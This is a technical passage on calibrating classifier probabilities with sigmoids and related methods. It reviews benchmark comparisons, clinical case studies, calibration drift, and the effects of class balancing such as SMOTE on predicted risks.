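Simulations show what a sigmoid does when the true risks are known, but not how often real classifiers need one. Benchmarks test this by running many classifiers on many real data sets. An early benchmark, *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2005), tested 2,000 models from seven families on each of seven problems. The best-calibrated probabilities came from neural networks, which were small at the time, and bagged trees, which average the predictions of many decision trees trained on random resamples of the data. SVMs and boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, did poorly. Their predictions crowded towards the middle of the scale, so a plot of observed frequency against predicted probability had an S shape, which a sigmoid corrects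 well. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil, 2012) reported that after calibration, boosted full-size trees gave better probabilities than SVMs, neural networks and bagged trees, even when those were calibrated too.

Neural networks later lost their reputation for good calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the new network's was far higher than its accuracy. The ECE grew as networks became deeper and wider, and as developers used less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same images got worse, so the network became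 more accurate but less well calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that the simplest of several corrections, a one-parameter version of Platt scaling that they named temperature scaling, was often the best.

### Temperature scaling has a slope and no intercept

Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by a single number T, the temperature:

p_cal = sigmoid(logit(p) / T)

Temperature scaling is the log-odds sigmoid with slope 1/T and an intercept of 0, where T is the temperature. A developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set. Predictions become less extreme when T is above 1 and more extreme when it is below 1. A prediction of 50% stays at 50% at any temperature, so a classifier that picks the more probable of two classes still makes the same choices.

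This restriction does little harm when the classes are about equally common, as in many image collections, but it matters more when the outcome is rare. Suppose 10% of patients have the event, and a model counts each patient's evidence twice. A patient with true log-odds of -1.10 (a risk of 25%) has evidence worth +1.10 on top of the population's -2.20. Doubling that evidence gives log-odds of 0, or a risk of 50%. Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a constant, so it leaves the estimate at 50%. The right correction has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of -1.10, which returns the patient to 25%.

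### Nearly 2,000 experiments on existing predictions

*CalArena* (Berta and colleagues, May 2026) is the largest comparison of calibration methods so far. Each of its nearly 2,000 experiments pairs one data set with one trained classifier. The calibration methods learn from the classifier's predictions on validation data, and the benchmark scores the corrected predictions on test data. The main measure is the fall in the Brier score, which can come only from better calibration.

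For outcomes with two classes, Berta and colleagues compared 19 methods on three groups of experiments:

- Classical tabular models: 832 experiments with eight kinds of classifier on 104 data sets. The classifiers were logistic regression, two kinds of random forest, three programs for boosted trees and two neural networks.
- Advanced tabular models: 314 experiments with 11 newer neural networks, including tabular foundation models, on 30 data sets.
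- Images: 13 experiments with deep networks. Four used breast ultrasound images, four used pneumonia images, and five asked whether a photograph showed an animal or a machine.

The table gives the average fall in the Brier score for some of the methods. Quadratic scaling is the sigmoid on log-odds with an added squared term.

| Correction | Classical tabular | Advanced tabular | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
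| Sigmoid on log-odds | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.0339 |
| Sigmoid on probabilities | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.0108 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 | 0.0014 | 0.0281 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 | 0.0025 | 0.0317 |
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.0025 | 0.0321 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | 0.0015 | 0.0302 |

Removing an error of 5.5 percentage points from every prediction would produce a fall of 0.0030 (0.055²). The fall of 0.0339 on images corresponds to an error of 18 points. The gains varied widely between data sets. The 95% interval for the sigmoid on log-odds was ±0.0039 for the classical models and ±0.0048 for the advanced ones, so both intervals include zero. On images it was ±0.0153, so the interval excludes zero.

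Berta and colleagues ranked the methods, including no calibration, by win rate, the share of its competitors that a method beats in an average experiment. On the classical models, the uncalibrated predictions had a win rate of about 0.5 and the best method only about 0.6, so no method improved on them consistently. The sigmoid on probabilities had a lower win rate than no calibration, although its average Brier score was slightly better. A tiny loss lowers the win rate as much as a large one, while the average depends heavily on the few classifiers that were badly miscalibrated. A developer who calibrates every model this way should therefore expect many small losses and occasional large gains.

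Results were clearer for the advanced models. Quadratic scaling, beta calibration and a smooth spline curve each had a win rate above 0.7, while the uncalibrated predictions stayed below 0.5. On images, the sigmoid on log-odds came first with a win rate above 0.8, and the uncalibrated networks were below 0.2. However, the 13 image experiments use only three data sets, and the benchmark's intervals treat the experiments as independent. The win rate therefore overstates the evidence that this method would also come first at a hospital with a different kind of image.

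Across the three groups, quadratic scaling, the sigmoid on log-odds and beta calibration had the highest average win rates. All three are logistic regressions on some form of the log-probabilities, with two or three parameters. The intercept also helped, because the sigmoid on log-odds had a larger average gain in every group than temperature scaling, which has no intercept.

More flexible methods gained little from their flexibility. Berta and colleagues also learned the calibration map with boosted trees, using early stopping to prevent overfitting, an advantage the other methods did not have. The trees still did worse than the dedicated calibration methods in most cases. One tree program did better on the classical tabular data when its trees were shallower and its map could never decrease, both of which make the map more like a sigmoid.

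For a clinical model that distinguishes between several diagnoses, a developer can fit a separate sigmoid for each diagnosis against all the others and rescale the results to add up to 100%. In the 520 experiments with classical tabular models and several classes, this lowered the Brier score by 0.0050 on average. On image collections, it performed much worse than methods designed for many classes, and with 1,000 classes it performed worse than temperature scaling. Separate sigmoids are a reasonable choice for a handful of diagnoses.

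### A benchmark in which Platt scaling did worse

In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) judged Platt scaling less favourably. They ran 21 classifiers on 30 binary data sets from TabArena, a curated collection of tabular problems. They trained on four fifths of each data set and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. They held out part of the training cases for calibration, trained the classifier on the rest and fitted one of five calibrators to the held-out cases.

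The five calibrators were Platt scaling, isotonic regression, beta calibration, Venn-Abers prediction and Pearsonify, a software package that builds intervals around predictions. Venn-Abers prediction runs isotonic regression twice for each new patient, once with the patient added to the calibration set as a non-event and once as an event. If the two results are p₀ and p₁, the prediction is p₁ / (1 - p₀ + p₁). If the 40 lowest-scoring calibration patients had no events, isotonic regression gives a new patient who scores below all of them a risk of 0. For the same patient, p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 1/41, so Venn-Abers prediction gives 1/42, or 2.4%, which is also Platt's softened target for 40 non-events.

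| Calibrator | Average change in log loss | Cases in which log loss improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers prediction | -14.17% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | -13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | -9.75% | 49.8% |

Isotonic regression raised log loss slightly on average, and Pearsonify raised it substantially. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests, so small differences between methods in this table mean little.

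Platt scaling helped in only half the cases but lowered the log loss by almost 10% on average, because it helped much more in those cases than it hurt in the others. For example, if half the cases improved by 22% and the other half worsened by 2.5%, the average improvement would be 9.75%. Gains can be large when a classifier makes very confident errors. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the share of events among the most similar training cases, gives a probability of 0 when none of them had the event. If the patient then has the event, the log loss is very large, and almost any correction that raises the probability above 0 will reduce the loss.

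The strongest classifiers gained the least from calibration. Uncalibrated versions of TabICL (a tabular foundation model), CatBoost (a boosted-tree program) and the explainable boosting machine (which adds up a separate curve for each predictor) all ranked ahead of their calibrated versions on log loss. Calibration usually worsened log loss for CatBoost but usually improved it for linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that assumes normally distributed predictors. TabPFN, another foundation model, was an exception among the strong models because beta calibration improved its rank.

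### The input to the sigmoid

The benchmarks may disagree partly because they fitted the sigmoid on different scales. In CalArena, the sigmoid on log-odds gained about twice as much as the sigmoid on probabilities for the classical models, five times as much for the advanced models and three times as much on images. These gaps are expected mathematically, since only the log-odds version can leave well-calibrated predictions unchanged.

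Manokhin and Grønhaug describe their input only as the "uncalibrated score" and don't specify whether it is a probability or a log-odds. Their results look more like those of a sigmoid on probabilities. A sigmoid on log-odds is beta calibration with one parameter fewer, and in CalArena the two had the same average gain on the 30 TabArena data sets. But in Manokhin and Grønhaug's TabArena results, beta calibration improved the log loss far more often than Platt scaling did. This comparison can't settle the question, because the two studies used different classifiers and different scores.

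CalArena uses scikit-learn's implementation of the sigmoid fitted to probabilities, so a developer who calibrates a random forest with scikit-learn 1.9 or earlier gets the weaker method. Logistic regression avoids the problem because scikit-learn fits the sigmoid to its decision score, which is already the log-odds.

Many hospitals receive only a model's probabilities and have to calculate the log-odds themselves. This could lose information, because single-precision storage rounds any probability with log-odds above about 17 to exactly 1. Berta and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with several classes, fitting temperature scaling and two related methods to both the networks' original outputs and the logarithms of their probabilities. Using the probabilities was never significantly worse.

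### The cost of the calibration set

CalArena compares calibrated and uncalibrated predictions from the same trained classifier, which isolates the effect of the calibration map. Manokhin and Grønhaug instead trained the uncalibrated classifier on all the training cases and the calibrated one on fewer, so their result combines the benefit of calibration with the loss from training on less data, as they acknowledge.

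All five calibrators lowered the AUC more often than they raised it. A sigmoid with a positive slope can't change the AUC, so the falls after Platt scaling come mostly from the smaller training set. The average changes were below 1%, so holding out data for calibration did little harm, but a classifier that was already well calibrated also had little to gain.

Suppose that holding out calibration cases raises a classifier's Brier score by 0.001. A perfect sigmoid would then leave the score 0.0005 worse than before if the classifier's calibration loss is 0.0005, but 0.019 better if the loss is 0.02.

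CalArena applies to a hospital that already has a trained model and some labelled patients. Manokhin and Grønhaug's result applies to a developer with a single data set who is deciding whether to set some of it aside for calibration. If the developer needs a validation set anyway, calibration takes no additional data from training, since Guo and colleagues point out that the set used to choose a network's settings can also be used for calibration.

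### How miscalibrated the classifiers were to begin with

Much of the difference between CalArena's tabular and image results comes from how miscalibrated the classifiers were before a sigmoid was fitted. Deep networks trained on images were badly overconfident, and every method in the table above improved them on average. Classifiers for tabular data were often already close to calibrated, which left little error for a sigmoid to remove. According to scikit-learn, logistic regression, one of the eight classical models, is the most likely of the common classifiers to be well calibrated without help.

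Boosted trees have also changed since 2005. The early studies used AdaBoost, which minimises an exponential loss. Programs such as XGBoost usually minimise log loss and restrict the size and influence of each tree, which probably explains why boosted trees now need less correction. Niculescu-Mizil found that boosting with log loss worked well for very small trees but badly for full-size ones.

Two examples from the 2005 research, reprinted in Silva Filho and colleagues' survey of calibration methods, show that a sigmoid fitted on probabilities suits an underconfident classifier but not an overconfident one. Platt scaling's success in 2005 came mostly from classifiers whose scores clustered towards the middle, and it doesn't carry over to an overconfident deep network unless the developer fits the sigmoid on log-odds.

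### The choice of score

The ranking of methods also depends on the score. For the 832 classical experiments in CalArena, the sigmoid on log-odds ranked 6th of 20 by Brier score and 17th by ECE. The method with the best ECE sorts the calibration cases into ten bins of equal size and replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. It improved the ECE by 0.024 on average but worsened the Brier score by 0.0044, the worst result of any method, because having only ten possible predictions lost much of the ranking of cases.

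The ranking of the methods changed again under log loss. Isotonic regression improved the average Brier score on the classical models by 0.0023 but raised the log loss by 0.16, because it can predict exactly 0 or 1 and some of those predictions were wrong. On images, the sigmoid on probabilities improved the log loss by 1.10 and the sigmoid on log-odds by 1.02, although the sigmoid on log-odds was far better by Brier score. The sigmoid on probabilities has a ceiling and a floor, so it removes the most extreme errors, which strongly affect log loss, but it corrects the other predictions less well. Since log loss can become infinite, Berta and colleagues used the Brier score as their main measure. For clinical risks, a prediction of 0 for a patient who has the event is a serious fault, so a developer should check the log loss too.

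### Why a constant prediction can win on ECE

One of Manokhin and Grønhaug's 21 classifiers always predicted the event rate in the training set, whatever the patient's data. It ranked first on the estimated calibration index, a measure related to ECE.

A constant prediction has two advantages on such measures. Its average error is close to 0 because the training and test sets have similar event rates. It also puts all the test cases into one bin, where the observed frequency varies little by chance. A classifier with varied predictions spreads the same cases over many bins, and the observed frequency in each bin differs from the prediction by chance, even if every prediction is the true risk. The ECE adds up the absolute values of these gaps, so they can't cancel.

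Suppose 1,000 test patients fall into ten groups of 100, with true risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 11%, 15%, 20% and 30%. The event rate is 10%. One model predicts each patient's true risk, and another predicts 10% for every patient. The table gives their expected scores, with one ECE bin for each distinct prediction.

| Prediction | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true risk | 0.76 | 0.021 | 0.082 |
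| 10% for everybody | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.090 |

The constant prediction has a better ECE than the true risks, although no model could improve on the true risks. The Brier score correctly ranks the true risks above the constant prediction. With more test patients, both ECEs shrink towards 0, but the model that distinguishes the patients still never has the better ECE.

The same weakness can make a poor calibration method look good. A map that replaces every prediction with the event rate in the calibration set gives a nearly perfect ECE but destroys the ranking. Berta and colleagues use this example to argue for measuring the change in the Brier score, which would rise sharply here. A developer who reports the ECE after Platt scaling should therefore also report the AUC and the Brier score.

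### Probabilities stated by language models

A language model can also give a probability in words, and a sigmoid can correct it like any other. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave language models a biological hypothesis and up to 16 results from related experiments, and asked for the probability that it was true. The hypotheses concerned the effects of drugs on genes in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and genetic variants linked to human traits. Half were true, so always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

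Two commercial models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, ranked the hypotheses usefully, with AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25. Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident, meaning that the stated probabilities were too low overall. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, calibrated probabilities with an AUC of 0.75 would have a Brier score of about 0.20.

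Platt scaling brought the models' calibration close to that of a model trained specifically for the task, but left the AUC unchanged. The probabilities were too low overall, so correcting them required an intercept, which temperature scaling lacks. Telling the models that half of the hypotheses were true improved calibration a little but made the ranking worse. Training improved both calibration and ranking, and the best trained version had an AUC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.177.

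The models used fewer than 100 distinct values, and a sigmoid can't separate hypotheses with the same value. The findings show that a model can rank cases usefully and still give probabilities no better than a constant, and that a small labelled sample can fix this. The questions were about laboratory results, so they don't show how well language models estimate a patient's risk.

### Test cases from the same population

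All these benchmarks draw their calibration and test cases from the same population. Guo and colleagues state this as an assumption, and Silva Filho and colleagues limit their survey to classifiers used in the setting where they were calibrated, allowing only for changes in the event rate or the costs of errors. TabArena excludes data sets whose cases were not independent draws from a single source. Manokhin and Grønhaug also split each data set so that every part had the same event rate.

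These benchmarks are designed so that the fitted intercept suits the test cases, so a sigmoid that overestimates risk at a clinic where the event is rarer would not score worse on them.

Testing a classifier on patients like those it trained on can also make recalibration look less useful than it is, because the classifier is often already close to calibrated. In Ebrahim's stroke data, where the models were applied to patients in other countries, a sigmoid fitted on 500 local patients cut the calibration error from 20 percentage points or more to about 2. The weak results for the 832 classical experiments therefore give developers a reason to check a new model's calibration before holding out patients for recalibration, but they don't justify skipping recalibration when a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere.

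## Studies on patient data, including models trained on resampled data

Benchmarks average over many data sets, so a hospital can't use them to predict how Platt scaling will affect a particular clinical model. Three studies from 2026 report calibration before and after Platt scaling on patient data, and their results differ widely.

Christodoulou, Vamvouras and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated and explainable multiparametric MRI radiomics for differentiating tumor positive disease*, studied patients treated for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Their model estimates whether an abnormality on a later scan is tumour or an effect of the treatment. They trained it on 179 scans and tested it on 45 scans from 34 other patients.

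In *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures*, Sun, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied intensive-care patients whose cultures had grown enterococci, a common cause of hospital infections. Their models estimate the probability that the bacteria resist the antibiotic vancomycin before laboratory resistance results are available. They developed the models on 552 admissions to a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2016 and tested them on 259 admissions from 2017 to 2022.

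Chakraborty and Bashar (2026), in *The crucial role of machine learning models in predicting current childhood asthma*, used a US health survey to predict whether children still had asthma. They fitted the sigmoid on 1,638 children and tested it on 2,808.

| Model | Test cases | Brier score before | Brier score after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma, extra trees | 45 | 0.229 | 0.132 | not reported | not reported |
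| Vancomycin, random forest | 259 | 0.138 | 0.131 | 1.41 | 0.94 |
| Vancomycin, XGBoost | 259 | 0.158 | 0.132 | 2.41 | 1.02 |
| Vancomycin, CatBoost | 259 | 0.133 | 0.126 | 1.46 | 1.01 |
| Asthma, XGBoost | 2,808 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Asthma, random forest | 2,808 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Asthma, support vector machine | 2,808 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

### Whether the starting model needed correcting

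The glioblastoma model gained most because its probabilities were very poor before calibration. It ranked the scans well, with an AUC of 0.887, but its Brier score of 0.229 was worse than the 0.205 it would have got by predicting 71%, the share of test scans with tumour, for every scan. The probabilities were poor at least partly because Christodoulou and colleagues trained the model with class weights, which give the rarer class the same total weight as the more common one. Tumour was present in 79% of the training scans, but the weighted model learned as if it were present in half of them, so its tumour probabilities were too low.

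Resampling the patients 5,000 times gave 95% intervals for the Brier score of 0.222 to 0.236 before calibration and 0.071 to 0.203 after it. The intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. The calibrated model's performance remains uncertain, though, because the upper end of its interval is barely better than the constant prediction. A support vector machine in the same study also achieved a low Brier score, 0.135, without calibration.

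The ECE fell from 0.275 to 0.084. If 45 scans were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold four or five, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.1 by chance. The remaining error of 0.084 is therefore consistent with good calibration, but the test set is too small to confirm it.

The three tree models for vancomycin resistance were underconfident, possibly because Sun and colleagues chose the models' settings by AUC, which does not penalise underconfidence. Sigmoid calibration brought all three calibration slopes close to 1. XGBoost's Brier score fell by 0.026, equivalent to removing an error of 16 percentage points from every prediction. For the other two models, the fall was equivalent to removing an error of about 8 points.

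Isotonic regression lowered the ECE further but gave calibration slopes of 0.48 for the random forest and 0.41 for XGBoost. On the log-odds scale, it therefore turned underconfident models into overconfident ones. Only CatBoost kept a good slope, at 1.00. A few patients whose calibrated risk is exactly 0 or 1 but who have the opposite outcome can lower the slope sharply while hardly changing the ECE.

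Two other vancomycin models needed little correction. LightGBM had a slope of 1.08, and a penalised logistic regression had a slope of 0.91 with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.18. That interval, from 259 admissions, is so wide that the corrected slopes of 0.94, 1.02 and 1.01 can't be told apart.

### Why the asthma models got worse

The asthma models were well calibrated before Platt scaling. Four of the five had slopes between 0.94 and 1.05, and the largest ECE was 0.016. Scaling raised the ECE of XGBoost from 0.015 to 0.024 and that of the support vector machine from 0.016 to 0.026. After scaling, all five models had intercepts between -0.09 and -0.17, so their probabilities were slightly too high.

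A calibration set of 1,638 children may be too small to prevent this, because the models separate the groups so well, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.95, that most outcomes are nearly certain in advance and provide little information about the intercept. The standard error of the intercept is roughly 1 / √(n × v), where v is the average of p(1 - p). For a well-calibrated model, v is about equal to the Brier score. With n = 1,638 and v = 0.071, the standard error is 0.09. The test set adds a sampling error of 0.07 to the measured intercept. The five models share the same calibration and test children, so sampling error would shift all five intercepts in the same direction, which is the pattern seen here.

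Chance does not fully explain the rise in XGBoost's Brier score. An intercept error of 0.125 on the log-odds scale would raise the score by less than 0.0003, but it rose by about 0.002. A likely reason is that the sigmoid had the wrong shape, as happens when a sigmoid is fitted to the raw probabilities of a model that is already calibrated. Chakraborty and Bashar do not report which input they used for the sigmoid.

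In one passage they also split the data into 60% for training and 40% for testing, but in another they describe three sets totalling 9,360 children, although the survey sample has 9,813. Isotonic regression did better than the sigmoid on the ECE of their random forest, which it lowered from 0.016 to 0.009, but the Brier score was 0.073 with both methods.

### Which input the sigmoid used

Christodoulou and colleagues do not specify the sigmoid's input either, and Sun and colleagues describe it only as predictions from cross-validation. The choice between probabilities and log-odds matters less for underconfident models. Between 30% and 70%, the log-odds are almost linear in the probability (at 70% they are 0.85, and the line 4p - 2 gives 0.80), so a sigmoid on either scale produces nearly the same correction when the predictions are concentrated in that range. The two versions differ most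 for models with many predictions near 0 or 1, such as the asthma models.

In *Probability calibration-based prediction of recurrence rate*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) predicted relapse within three years in 510 patients with lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Of these patients, 181 relapsed. The researchers scaled every classifier's output to between 0 and 1 and fitted the sigmoid to the result, without converting it to log-odds. They trained on 340 patients, tested on 170 and repeated this with 500 random splits.

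| Classifier | ECE before calibration | Brier score before calibration | Effect of calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 15.7 points | 0.212 | Improved |
| Random forest | 12.7 points | 0.201 | Improved |
| Support vector machine | 9.9 points | 0.194 | Improved |
| Logistic regression | 8.5 points | 0.188 | No improvement |
| Neural network | 8.2 points | 0.184 | No improvement |

Fan and colleagues call models with an ECE of 8 points well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model with the same Brier score would also have an ECE of about 8 points by chance if 170 patients fell evenly into ten bins. Logistic regression and the neural network therefore had no detectable calibration error for a sigmoid to remove. Averaging over 500 splits makes the comparison between classifiers more stable, but every split reuses the same 510 patients from one hospital.

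### Two parameters or a new set of coefficients

When a regression model transfers badly, a hospital can refit its intercept and slope, or re-estimate all the coefficients on local patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe an example of the second option, a coronary artery disease model developed on 5,677 patients with chest pain at 18 European and American centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its predictions in Innsbruck were too high and too extreme, with a calibration intercept of -1.04 and a slope of 0.63, and its AUC was only 0.69. Since 44% of the Innsbruck patients had the disease, the intercept implies an average prediction of roughly 65%. Re-estimating the coefficients on the Innsbruck data improved the calibration curve.

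The sample included about 2,150 patients with the disease and even more without it, which was more than enough to estimate new coefficients for a regression with a modest number of predictors. It was also more than enough to fit a sigmoid, whose intercept would have had a standard error of about 0.03. Van Calster and colleagues give no results for a two-parameter update, so the case does not show that new coefficients were necessary.

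The choice between recalibrating a model and refitting its coefficients depends on whether the predictors have the same relative importance in the new population. Suppose a model starts from log-odds of -1 and adds 1 for typical chest pain and 1 for diabetes, but diabetes makes no difference to risk at the new hospital. The model predicts 50% for a patient with only chest pain and for a patient with only diabetes, but their true risks are 50% and 27%. Recalibration must give both patients the same estimate, and if there are equally many of each, the best one is 38%. New coefficients can give them 50% and 27%, which also ranks the patient with chest pain above the patient with diabetes.

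If all the coefficients are too large by the same factor, as after simple overfitting, the sigmoid corrects them with two parameters, and re-estimating every coefficient only adds noise. Re-estimating a model with ten predictors requires eleven parameters, and a small hospital may not have enough events for that. The hospital also needs the patients' predictor values and the right to change the model. If it uses a commercial product that returns only a risk, it may be limited to a sigmoid.

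Van Calster and colleagues suggest starting with the intercept and estimating all the coefficients again when the local sample is relatively large.

### Calibration drift

A model's predictions can also become less accurate for its own population as that population changes, as happened with EuroSCORE in heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite models that predict whether in vitro fertilisation will lead to a live birth. Over about ten years, European clinics transferred fewer embryos at a time and froze more for later use, so the chance of success from one treatment changed for couples with the same characteristics.

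Changes in measurement have a similar effect. If a laboratory adopts a new test kit that raises every reading by the same amount, a logistic regression's log-odds shift by the same constant for every patient, and refitting the intercept corrects the risks. If the new kit is also less precise, the predictions become too extreme because the test result carries less information, so the slope needs correcting too.

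The vancomycin study shows how hard it is to detect drift in a rare patient group. The share of resistant bacteria rose from 60.7% in the development period to 66.4% in the later one, and reached 70.6% in the last three-year group. If the predictors explained none of the rise from 60.7% to 66.4%, the log-odds would shift by 0.25. With the slope held at 1, the intercept of the penalised logistic regression in the later period was 0.10, and its 95% interval of -0.22 to 0.43 is compatible with both no drift and the full shift of 0.25.

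Detecting a shift of 0.25 with 80% probability would require about 900 admissions. The hospital had 259 in six years, so collecting that many would take roughly 20 years, and the model would be long out of date by then.

Sun and colleagues fitted their sigmoids on predictions for admissions up to 2016, and the recalibrated predictions still had calibration slopes close to 1 for admissions from 2017 onwards. When they split the later period in two, LightGBM without recalibration had a slope of 0.97 on the first 150 admissions and 1.23 on the last 109. That difference is well within chance. The database also does not give patients' exact dates, so Sun and colleagues do not interpret these figures as a trend over calendar time.

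Van Calster and colleagues recommend continued local monitoring and mention methods that update a model continuously as new outcomes arrive. The sigmoid suits such updating because it has only two parameters, but the vancomycin figures show that the estimate of even one parameter is uncertain when a hospital sees about 40 relevant patients a year.

### Why developers balance their training data

Many clinical outcomes are rare, and a classifier can be right most of the time by never predicting them. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, recall a set of mammography data on which a decision tree reached an accuracy of about 97%, while always predicting the commoner class gave 97.68%. One response is to change the training data so that both classes are equally common. There are three usual ways:

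- Random undersampling discards non-events until as many remain as there are events.
- Random oversampling copies events until they are as numerous as non-events.
- SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates artificial events. It takes a real patient with the event, picks one of the five most similar patients who also had it, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them.

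By November 2026, more than 34,000 indexed works had cited the original 2002 SMOTE paper, over 5,000 of them from 2025 alone. Half of all the citing works came from outside computer science. Random undersampling shifts every patient's log-odds by a known constant, which Phelps and colleagues used in their simulations. If events make up a share π of the original data and half of the balanced data, a model that learns the balanced data perfectly has a calibration intercept of logit(π) on real patients. For an event rate of 10%, the intercept is -2.2, so a prediction of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 10%.

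### Ovarian tumours and logistic regression

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, drew attention to the problem in medicine. They used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian or nearby tumour, of whom 658 (20%) had a malignant one. They trained logistic regressions on 2,695 women with three predictors: age, the size of the tumour, and the number of small growths inside it. The remaining 674 women were the test set.

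Balancing did not improve the AUC, which was 0.79 to 0.80 for every method. It lowered the calibration intercept from about 0.05 to between -1.32 and -1.50, close to the theoretical prediction of a shift of -1.44, the log-odds of the training event rate.

Balancing did change the classification at a threshold of 50%. It raised the share of malignant tumours the model found from about 30% to 69–75%, and lowered the share of benign tumours it correctly cleared from 96% to 74–78%. Lowering the ordinary model's threshold to 19%, the event rate in the training data, had a similar effect without changing the probabilities. The balanced models also overestimated risk so much that using them for decisions at thresholds of 30% or higher did more harm than treating nobody.

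The accompanying simulations covered 24 scenarios with event rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, each repeated 2,000 times and tested on 100,000 simulated patients. At an event rate of 1%, the median calibration intercept after balancing was -4.5 or lower, close to the theoretical -4.6. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues then refitted the models' intercepts on the original, unbalanced training data, which brought the median calibration intercept to between -0.07 and 0.03, with one exception. The exception was ordinary logistic regression with 24 predictors, which could not be fitted properly after undersampling 2,500 patients with a 1% event rate left about 25 events and 25 non-events.

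Refitting the intercept did not change the slope. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent random oversampling, produced slopes below 1. Copying each of 25 events about 99 times produces thousands of events from only 25 patients, so the model overfits chance patterns among them. Undersampling produced slopes that varied greatly between simulated data sets because the model was trained on so few patients. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues concluded that balancing followed by recalibration is worth the effort only if balancing improves how well the model ranks patients by risk, which it did not in their study.

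### Ten clinical data sets

Later work extended these results to other classifiers. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) trained models on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients and event rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them on balanced data, changing nothing else. The models ranged from logistic regression and boosted trees to neural networks and TabPFN.

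The median AUC fell by 0.002 with random oversampling and by 0.01 with SMOTE, and undersampling did not change it significantly. The Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. Undersampling improved the AUC noticeably in only one case, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Its AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but its Brier score also rose, from 0.016 to 0.118.

For five models, the table compares the calibration intercept reported by Andersen and colleagues with the log-odds of the event rate, which is the intercept a pure shift would produce.

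| Outcome and event rate | Model | Expected intercept | Random oversampling | Random undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, 11.1% | Logistic regression | -2.08 | -2.08 | -2.12 | -2.05 |
| Raised ketones in type 1 diabetes, 21.6% | Logistic regression | -1.29 | -1.32 | -1.38 | -1.27 |
| Self-reported diabetes, 13.9% | Neural network | -1.82 | -1.71 | -1.83 | -1.47 |
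| Undiagnosed diabetes, 4.0% | XGBoost | -3.18 | -3.27 | -3.42 | -1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, 4.6% | Gradient boosting | -3.03 | -0.91 | -3.16 | -0.36 |

Undersampling gave nearly the expected intercept with every model, and random oversampling and SMOTE did so with logistic regression. With the boosted trees, SMOTE shifted the risks much less than expected. A tree can draw narrow boundaries around SMOTE's artificial patients, so it assigns high risks where they lie and lower risks to real patients nearby. Logistic regression is too rigid to do this. Random oversampling had the same effect on the boosted trees for death in intensive care, probably because the trees memorised the copied patients.

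After undersampling or oversampling, the logistic regressions need little correction beyond a shift in the intercept, which a developer can calculate in advance. With boosted trees and SMOTE, the developer needs held-out patients to find the intercept. SMOTE also lowered the calibration slope, from 0.91 without balancing to 0.62 for the neural network, and from 0.87 to 0.71 for the intensive-care model.

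Andersen and colleagues left the effect of recalibration to future work. One of their comparisons also may not isolate the effect of resampling. Even on the original data, the logistic regression for cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes had an intercept of -3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201, whereas a constant prediction would have scored about 0.03. These figures would be expected if the model already compensated for the rare outcome in some other way, such as class weights.

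### One recalibration step after SMOTE

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that recalibration undoes the damage from resampling. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting on five public data sets, with five-fold cross-validation and ten random seeds. Only one data set was medical, the records of 768 women of Pima heritage tested for diabetes. The others concerned credit, income, speech sounds and yeast genes. To recalibrate the models, Liu used 30% of each training fold as the calibration set.

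| Training | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.111 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.861 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.863 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.114 | 0.867 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.108 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.846 |

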